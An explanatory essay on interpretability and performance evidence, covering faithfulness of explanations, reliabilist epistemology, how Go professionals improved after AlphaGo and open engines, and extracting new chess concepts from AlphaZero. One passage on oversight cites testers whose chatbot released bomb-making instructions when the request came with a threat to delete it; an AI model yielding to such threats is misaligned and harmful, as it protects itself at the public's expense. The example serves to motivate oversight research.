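# When Interpretability Is Needed to Learn from or Trust AI Performance

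## What it means to judge an AI system by its performance alone

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs. The word also refers to research that seeks this understanding. The research exists because most current AI systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can inspect every one of these numbers and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another, but they can count how often its answers are right.

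Whether performance alone is enough to judge an AI system seems to depend on the case. Nobody could fully explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that beat top Go professionals, but players still thought them well worth studying. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan and nobody can explain why, many people think the applicant has a grievance, even if the software is right about most borrowers. Perhaps the stakes make the difference. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses a version of this idea by the philosopher Scott Robbins. On his view, people owe each other reasons for hitting someone but not for craving Chinese food, and AlphaGo's moves are like the craving because they can't harm anyone. That seems right about when people are owed an explanation, but a Go player may still badly want one in order to improve.

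### The terms

*Performance evidence* is what people know about a system from its results alone, such as AlphaGo's win rate or the share of a lender's approved borrowers who repaid. A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see without understanding how it gets from one to the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a function may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as in a deep neural network, or that a company may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. Publishing a secret function would let people inspect it but would not make it any less complicated.

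An *inherently interpretable model* is simple enough that people can read its actual decision rule. Rudin's example uses three rules about age and the number of past crimes to predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. She uses this comparison to dispute the common belief that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Her case is strongest when the data are already meaningful quantities, such as age or income. She grants that deep learning brought major gains for images, though she thinks those models can also be made partly interpretable.

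A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Buchholz (2022) gives a typical example in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*: the applicant did not get the loan on an income of £30,000, but would have got it on £45,000. This explanation may be true and useful to the applicant without describing the model's internal workings.

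A *faithful explanation* matches what the system computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with a merely plausible one, which convinces people. Rudin shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the available data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, but that rule would give a false account of how the first model made them.

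Asking people whether an explanation looks right, or checking whether it helps them, does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a language system's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool, even though the highlighting would have no connection with how the system reached its answers. A more suitable test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg want such tests for supposedly interpretable models too, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

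We probably can't expect an explanation to be completely faithful to the model. Rudin observes that an explanation that captured everything would be the model itself. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a related result, that an AI system in a complex environment can't perform well and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough for people to grasp. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. How much faithfulness someone needs depends on what they want the explanation for.

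### Learning, relying, overseeing

Someone may want to learn from an AI system. For example, a Go player may want to play better without a program's help, so the player has to acquire the knowledge themselves.

A user may only want to rely on an AI system, which means knowing whether to act on its output. Writers usually discuss this as trust, but the word has more than one meaning. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) uses "reliance" only for confidence based on past performance, and "trust" for a conscious acceptance of risk, directed at an agent such as a physician. In these terms, a doctor could rely on a scanner as people rely on a lift, while the patient trusts the doctor.

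People who oversee an AI system want to detect, correct or stop what it does wrong, and a record of its results may not be enough for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of testers who find that a request for bomb-making instructions gets past a chatbot's safeguard if it comes with a threat to delete the chatbot. The testers do not know from this result why the safeguard fails, which component is at fault or how to repair it.

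A system can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Years of repayment records may be enough for a lender to rely on its model, but an official who must check the model for discrimination needs much more. Buchholz argues more generally that what counts as a good explanation depends on the topic, the person who receives it and the goal. A method that suits the lender's analyst may therefore be wrong for the applicant.

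### What "the system's reasoning" can refer to

People who ask for a system's reasoning may mean its internal computation, the arithmetic that turned an input into an output. In a sense this is always available. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) notes that one could dump the contents of a computer's memory at every instruction, or print all of a network's weights and activations. Such a record would be accurate but useless to anyone.

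They may instead mean the search or intermediate work that a system shows. Many game programs use tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores where they lead. A record of this search shows part of how the program chose its move. But when a neural network supplies the scores, a reader can see that one sequence scored better than another without seeing why. Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, called a chain of thought, but these steps may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes such text among the explanations whose faithfulness researchers have to test, because fluent and persuasive prose can leave out the computation that influenced the output.

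Or they may mean a story told afterwards, such as a commentator's account of a surprising Go move, or text from a second program trained on human-written explanations. Sheh and Monteath think that a user puzzled by a service robot may be better off with an account they can accept than with the true one. After an accident or in a legal inquiry, however, they want the explanation to describe the process that actually made the decision. They add that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

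### A first criterion

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a criterion for when interpretability is necessary. They give software that places advertisements, sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding as examples of systems that work without it. They argue that explanations are unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough, to trust its decisions even though it is not perfect. The aircraft example shows that high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability.

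They argue that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete specification of the problem. This differs from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and include in their calculations. They cannot do the same with a requirement that nobody managed to write down. A tester cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or may overlook a bias it would have ruled out had it thought of it. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels while its designers left out whether patients will stick to the treatment. In such cases, an explanation is one way to reveal what the specification leaves out.

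The criterion separates the two opening examples as long as AlphaGo is only meant to win. The rules of Go settle who has won, and a lost game does little harm, whereas no formula settles whether a loan decision was fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count scientific understanding as an incomplete problem. They argue that nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so people who seek it have to ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. By that reasoning, AlphaGo also presents an incomplete problem once a player wants to learn from it, because "teach me something about Go" is not a complete specification in the way that "win the game" is.

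The exemption for well-validated systems is weak because it sets no threshold. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that predicted Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than signs of disease. A hospital that positions its patients differently could get quite different results. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. Validation therefore has to cover the conditions of use, and it is not always obvious which conditions matter.

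### Reliability or reasons

The criterion raises an older philosophical question about what entitles anyone to believe the result of a process they cannot follow. Reliabilists answer that the proven reliability of the process can be enough. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed this answer for computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps of the justification. Someone who knows the hardware can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no one has the time and memory to do this for most scientific computing. If belief required such a check, scientists would not be entitled to believe most of their computed results.

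*Grounds for trust* adapts its solution from the work of the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. In the paper's version, a person is justified in believing a proposition at a given time if they believe it then as a result of a reliable process. For computational reliabilism, the process is a computer simulation and the proposition is a claim about its results. Goldman's own example is that a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

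There has to be evidence that the machine is reliable, and the philosophers Durán and Formanek name four sources of it. The first is verification and validation, which check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. The other two are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable in fact. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who appeals to a verification method, for example, must have reasons to think that method is reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends.

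Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and insists that a reliable system must have a propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a good track record. His cautionary example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising alone. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because nothing in science supports inferring criminality from a face. In his view, inspecting the network would not provide that support, though he allows that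 an advocate of explanation could reply that a good post hoc method might show that the features it used were irrelevant. Either way, the objection to the network depends on knowledge about the world that no test score provides.

The best-known objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. The objection is weaker against Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism than against simpler ones, because a scientist with validation studies has the evidence of reliability that Norman lacks. It still counts against using a system before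 anyone has checked its reliability, even if the system happens to be reliable.

Others argue that a person affected by a decision needs to know the reasons for it, and that a system's average performance is not enough. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, connects this need to challenge and appeal, since someone who does not know how a decision was made can hardly contest it. The philosopher Alex John London has replied, with medicine in mind, that experts often lack such knowledge themselves. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works. Buijsman thinks the comparison fails because those doctors could still explain why they prescribed the drug, which was that it had helped similar patients. Their reason was itself evidence of performance, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they look, at least when the choice is between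 treatments rather than verdicts on a person.

Reliabilists also object to explanation itself. Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a tool for explaining a black box needs its own justification, so the demand for transparency only moves from the model to the tool. Buijsman replies that this regress need not start. In a statement like the £45,000 one, the described change in the input really does change the output, and anyone with access to the model can check this. Such a statement is incomplete, though, and he concedes that no existing tool makes a black box fully transparent.

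### Interpretability as a means

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions the demand for interpretability. People want it as a means to other goals, she argues, so for each goal one should ask whether other means would do. Buijsman goes through her argument goal by goal. If the goal is justified belief, reliability may supply it. If the goal is to prevent discrimination, auditors can measure outcomes across groups and examine the training data. When a doctor and a program agree or disagree, it helps to know which features each used, since agreement is stronger evidence when they used different ones. Tests can identify the features a classifier tracks without anyone following its steps. Krishnan allows that other means may not suffice in some cases, such as when scientists seek causal explanations or when the public will not accept opaque systems however well they work.

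Buijsman accepts much of this, especially the part about discrimination, but disagrees about individual cases. A system that is right 95 times in 100 may still be wrong about a particular patient. Statistical methods can flag that patient as unlike the training data, but they cannot show whether the system handled the unusual case sensibly. When two people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, they list the facts they used and also ask each other why they weighed them as they did.

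In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), interpretability researchers survey work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They quote Krishnan's complaint that the field treats one possible solution as if it were the problem, and they call for comparisons with other methods wherever safety is the aim. Explanations can do poorly in such comparisons. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), earlier studies suggest that giving people explanations does not reliably improve their performance on the task the model is meant to support.

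## Go after AlphaGo: what professionals learned from a program that gave no reasons

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Professionals have studied similar programs ever since. Archives hold tournament games from long before the match and from after it, so researchers can check whether the professionals got better, and roughly when.

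### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with tree search. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves strong human players had made in about 30 million positions, so its output was in effect an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play each move. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and was trained on games the program had played against itself.

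To choose a move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for that move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. When a simulation reached a position that was new to the search, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. It then used this number to update the averages for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

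At first the formula favours moves that a human would probably play. As the search tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the move's results count for more. The search tends to pass over an improbable move early on, but may eventually try it because $N(s)$ keeps growing. If the results are good, the search returns to it.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played it because its search rated it higher than the moves humans were likely to play.

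### What experts made of Move 37

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects the memories of two people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul for the match, recalls that players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where a colleague, Lucas Baker, was explaining the games to the room. Baker paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move. People in the room, including some who had helped build the program, spent the next hour or two trying to guess its plan.

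Silver credits the move with winning the game. Later, stronger engines rate it as very good but not the only good choice, and their estimate of who was ahead hardly changes when they reach it. The network in KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, assigns the move a probability of about one quarter before any search. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore reflects human habit more than how hard the move was to find.

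Professionals could learn from Move 37 that a fifth-line shoulder hit was sometimes playable, and that other rules they had grown up with might be wrong too. Lee said AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Learning when to play a fifth-line shoulder hit was much harder. In a comment on an essay by Henrik Karlsson, an experienced amateur says that a single engine move is not much use for learning, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can make a different move best.

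Players had little besides AlphaGo's moves to learn from. DeepMind never published the program's code, though in May 2017 it released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that players heatedly debated the reasons behind AlphaGo's moves, and that nobody could ask the program what it would have done if the opponent had replied differently.

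### Moves first, working later

People could not run AlphaGo themselves, but they could run Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the delay between the two programs to ask whether professionals had learned from AlphaGo's moves alone. They collected about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020, and used Leela Zero to rate each one.

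Their measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the winning chance after the engine's preferred move minus the winning chance after the player's actual move, both as estimated by the engine. The average gap was 3.52 percentage points but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of poor moves made up much of the loss.

Over each player's first 50 moves, the gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after the release of Leela Zero. Over moves 51 to 140, it did not clearly narrow after either event. Shin and colleagues suggest that these later positions may be too complex and too varied across matches for players to find new strategies.

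Something else might have changed in late 2017. To check, the researchers compared professionals who had access to the software with South Korean professionals who were doing military service during the same months. Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Most stay on base apart from short leave every other month, and have neither the time nor the powerful computer needed to study with the software. The gap fell for players with access and stayed roughly flat for those in the army.

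In their 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues estimated that access to the programs narrowed the gap by 0.278 percentage points after October 2017, a statistically significant effect. Their estimate for the period between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero was 0.076 points, which was not significant. Military service might have changed the gap by itself, so they also looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, and found no significant effect.

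They conclude that professionals learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. There is fairly good evidence that players improved once they had the tools, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught them nothing. The estimate of 0.076 has a standard error of 0.133, so the data are compatible with anything from a widening of about 0.18 points to a narrowing of about 0.34, a range that includes the later effect of 0.278.

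The dates are also uncertain. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first public release of a strong AI Go program to February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela came out. If that date is right, professionals could already consult an engine during the last eight months of the period when they supposedly had only AlphaGo's moves.

### What the screen showed

The "reasoning processes" in these papers were numbers and sequences of moves on a screen. An appendix to the 2020 paper describes tools such as Lizzie, which displayed Leela Zero's analysis. Coloured circles marked the engine's suggested moves, each with an estimated winning chance. The display also showed the continuation the engine predicted after a move, and a graph tracked the winning chances over the whole game. Players who disagreed with the engine could try their own move, see how much it lowered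 their estimated winning chance, and see the engine's reply.

This display showed the engine's search and its scores. It was probably faithful to the search, because the engine did choose moves by comparing such lines, but it showed nothing about the inside of the network. If the engine gave one position a 62% chance of winning and a similar one 48%, the player had to work out why, perhaps by noticing that a group of stones was weaker than it looked. Researchers have since tried to extract such ideas directly from a chess program's network.

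Choi and colleagues describe the same generation of software in nearly opposite terms, writing that current AI can predict good moves but cannot explain why certain patterns are better. The two teams seem to disagree more about what "explain" means than about what the software did. Shin and colleagues consider it enough to see the engine's candidate moves and predicted continuations. Choi and colleagues want the reason one line is better, and they think strong players benefit because they can work that out for themselves.

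A human teacher would usually give the reason for a move. One contributor to the online discussion *how go players disempower themselves to ai* complains that engines do not communicate off the board, and that their great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. Dharna and colleagues point out that newer models can justify their actions in English. These justifications might supply the missing reasons, provided they describe what the model computed.

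### Better moves, and new ones

For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They simulated 10,000 game patterns for each move. Their Decision Quality Index is 100% minus the difference in win rate between KataGo's move and the player's, so a player who matches KataGo scores 100%. The index changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

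The Novelty Index measures how early a game's sequence of moves becomes different from every earlier game in the researchers' data. It equals 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence new, so a game that first departs from known sequences on its tenth move scores 50. Each new game adds to the known sequences, so novelty should get harder over time. The index did tend to fall, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

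In a regression that adjusts for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones before superhuman AI arrived. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points, and novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than that. This extra improvement is the paper's main result on novelty. Adding up the coefficients shows that novel moves were still about 0.09 points worse than familiar ones, so most of the original gap had closed.

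Perhaps the players had simply memorised what the engine did. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this idea:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose. (Karlsson's essay misreports the 40% as a share of the improvement.)
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well.
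- They took the moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. These improved too.
- They recalculated novelty using only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and still found the jump.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that the engine played against itself, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. Moves that players had copied from such games would then no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

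These tests make it unlikely that players only recited long sequences. The first is the least convincing, because a player may have memorised an engine's second choice, or the top choice of an engine other than KataGo. The tests also do not rule out memorisation of joseki, the standard corner exchanges that professionals learn and can use in thousands of different games. By move 21 the whole-board position may be new even though each corner is familiar. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, and they leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

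Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, also found a similar improvement when they compared 749,190 professional moves with an engine's solutions, with the largest gains early in the game. The 2023 version of the paper adds that players made fewer and smaller errors. Younger players improved more, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, report that the effect exceeded half a percentage point within a year of the free engine's release in early 2017 and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. This timing fits the earlier release date better than October 2017.

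### Fewer patterns, more complicated games

Professionals began to play more alike after Go engines became available, at least in the corners. If they had learned general principles from the engines, they might have applied them in many different ways. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of play. After the first public program was released, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The new most popular pattern, which had almost never appeared before, soon accounted for 18.7% by itself.

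The best players changed most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of ranked players, against 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players understood the new patterns better and knew how to continue from them. They may be right, but the figures show only that top players adopted the patterns, which they could have done without understanding them. In its work on move quality, the same team found that less skilled players got the larger marginal benefit, so the players who copied most may not have learned the most.

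Players' agreement with engines also rose fastest in the opening, where copying is easiest. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large dataset of professional games, reports that agreement with AI grew very sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves and much less in later moves. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train with KataGo every day and reproduce its suggestions rather than develop their own style.

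None of this contradicts the finding on novelty, because players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns in an order that no earlier game contains. The apparent loss of diversity also depends on how it is measured. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, using a measure of diversity based on the first two moves. By this measure, diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when the strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its earlier level within a few years.

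Beheim links the longer decline to a change in who played whom, as a few large communities replaced many small ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the program's effect from that of the networks that spread its moves. For the corner patterns, though, 15 stable years were followed by a sudden tripling, so the engines are the most likely cause.

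Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure how complicated the positions were. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point on the board, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. By repeating this many times, they built a network linking groups of stones and contested areas whose predictions tended to shift together. They call the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links *strategic tension*. It is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

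In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. General improvement probably doesn't explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues interpret the rise as a shift in strategy that players learned from AI, and they link its beginning to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But those programs probably taught professionals little, since in 2008 the best of them still needed a large handicap to beat a professional, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with AI. The peak after 2016 fits the influence of AlphaGo and its successors better.

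The same paper finds that human error rates in balanced games keep rising through the late middlegame as fights accumulate. Players now enter more complicated positions than they used to, but still find them hard to play. This agrees with the 2021 finding that the gap did not clearly narrow after each player's 50th move.

### Did the explanations cause the learning?

All the figures on move quality depend on an engine's evaluations. The 2021 study rated players with Leela Zero, a program they may have trained with. Players who had picked up its habits would have scored better even if some of those habits had no value. There are good reasons to trust engines in general. Beheim notes that no human has reached 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win a game, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Shin and colleagues also checked their measure against the results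 of games between humans. Winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88, a real but small difference compared with the variation from move to move. An engine may still overrate a move that works only if the player finds a string of difficult follow-ups. Superhuman programs also have weaknesses, which some people have exploited with a simple strategy.

Even if the improvement is real, we cannot tell which feature of the open programs mattered by comparing the soldiers with other professionals, because the soldiers went without all of the features at once. The programs showed winning chances and variations, but they were also opponents that never got tired, and they could produce as many games as anyone wanted. Before that, players had a fairly small collection of AlphaGo's games.

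Karlsson doubts that the explanations made players better. His impression from online forums is that people who use Lizzie look for the moves where their chance of winning suddenly drops and study those, without looking much at the engine's reasoning. He suggests that players improved by taking in huge amounts of engine play, and that explanations may even have held them back before. Human players tend to follow rules they can put into words, because such rules make the game simple enough to think about. An engine works through specific variations without using such rules, so someone who watches enough of its play might learn to recognise good moves without being able to say what makes them good.

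The commenter on his essay thinks forum users, who are mostly beginners and casual players, are a poor guide to what professionals do. He cites Michael Redmond as a counterexample, a top-ranked professional who studies variations in depth when he analyses games online. Suppose the engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation. The player can try the refutation, see how the engine responds, and discover that the refutation fails because of one particular stone, which the player will know to look for next time. The commenter adds that this may still be pattern recognition, with the variations supplying well-chosen examples.

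If so, Karlsson may be partly right, and so may Shin and colleagues. The players would have learned from a great many examples, and they could get useful ones by querying the program about moves that nobody had played. A record of AlphaGo's games, however long, would not let them do this. An experiment could test how much the answers matter by giving one group of players unlimited games against an engine, a second group the same games with their mistakes marked, and a third group the variations as well. None of these studies made this comparison.

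A player who only wants to win the next game can copy a program's moves without understanding them. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program in an online tournament match against a much stronger player, and later confessed. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in the rest of her career.

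## Chess: taking new concepts out of AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Go professionals could see which line an engine preferred, but they had to work out for themselves why it was better. In chess, researchers have tried to extract that kind of knowledge from the neural network of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, and teach it to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became much stronger than any human player. Like AlphaGo, it chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search.

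AlphaZero's network also contains a lot of ordinary chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) identified many human concepts in the network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce for a given position. This method only finds concepts that people already have names for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that people do not have.

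"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumes that AlphaZero stores each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, described by a vector. Work on other networks gives this assumption some support, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero stores differently.

### Separating the chosen line from the rejected ones

Schut and colleagues began their search for concepts with positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Anything only the stronger version had learned was probably learned late in training, and so fairly complex.

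They then ran AlphaZero's search from each position. They recorded the network's activations along the line that the search chose, and along other lines that it had rated lower or explored less. To find what set the chosen line apart, they solved this problem:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, with one number for each neuron in a layer. The layer's activations after $t$ moves are $z_t^+$ on the chosen line and $z_{t,j}^-$ on a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the chosen line, and $\tilde{T}$ is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off. The product $v^\top z$ multiplies each activation by the matching number in $v$ and adds up the results, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. The constraint requires the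 concept to be at least as strong on the chosen line as on the rejected lines at every step. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, so the vector depends on few neurons. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. But a vector of zeros satisfies the constraint as printed and has the smallest possible norm, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher than the alternative by some positive margin.

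Suppose the layer had only three neurons and the margin were 1. After one move, the activations are (4, 3, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 0, 1) on a rejected line. After two moves, they are (5, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1). The differences are (2, 3, 0) and (2, −1, 1), and the dot product of $v$ with each must be at least 1. The vector (0, 1, 2) gives 3 and 1, which satisfies the constraints, but its norm is 3. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives exactly 1 both times and has a norm of 0.5, the smallest of any vector that satisfies the constraints. The concept is then whatever the first neuron responds to. The second neuron showed the largest difference after one move, but after two it was less active on the chosen line than on the rejected one.

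The same vector can pick out further examples. A new position is a *prototype* of the concept if the first neuron is at least as active on the chosen line as on the alternative throughout the continuation. Prototypes later became the teaching material.

In the real network, finding a vector shows very little. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons each, far more than the number of comparisons a few lines of play provide. Some vector will therefore nearly always separate the lines, even if it only describes an accident of one position. Most of the evidence that a vector is meaningful has to come from the filters applied afterwards.

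### Which concepts were worth keeping

Schut and colleagues tested whether a concept could be taught by training another network on it. The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training. They used the latest copy that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others it had not seen. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

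Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. They improved as much from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as they would have from 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This teaching test filtered out 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so they seem to have learned about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the specific concept.

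The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's. In one layer the activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions, while those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each collection:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\|^2$$

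The $u_i^h$ are the main directions for human games and the $u_i^a$ are those for AlphaZero's. The coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are chosen to give the best fit, and $k$ is the number of directions used. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better than the human ones. In the toy example, suppose $k$ is 1, the human direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The human direction leaves an error of 0.16 and AlphaZero's 0.09, so the score is 0.07 and the concept is kept. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

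This measure is objective, but it compares samples of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, which is slightly different from measuring what people know. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one prototype of a concept that survived the filters, for example, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster who saw the puzzle put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3.

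The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but Black's king is now weaker. A few moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. After this sacrifice, White is better if the black pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't.

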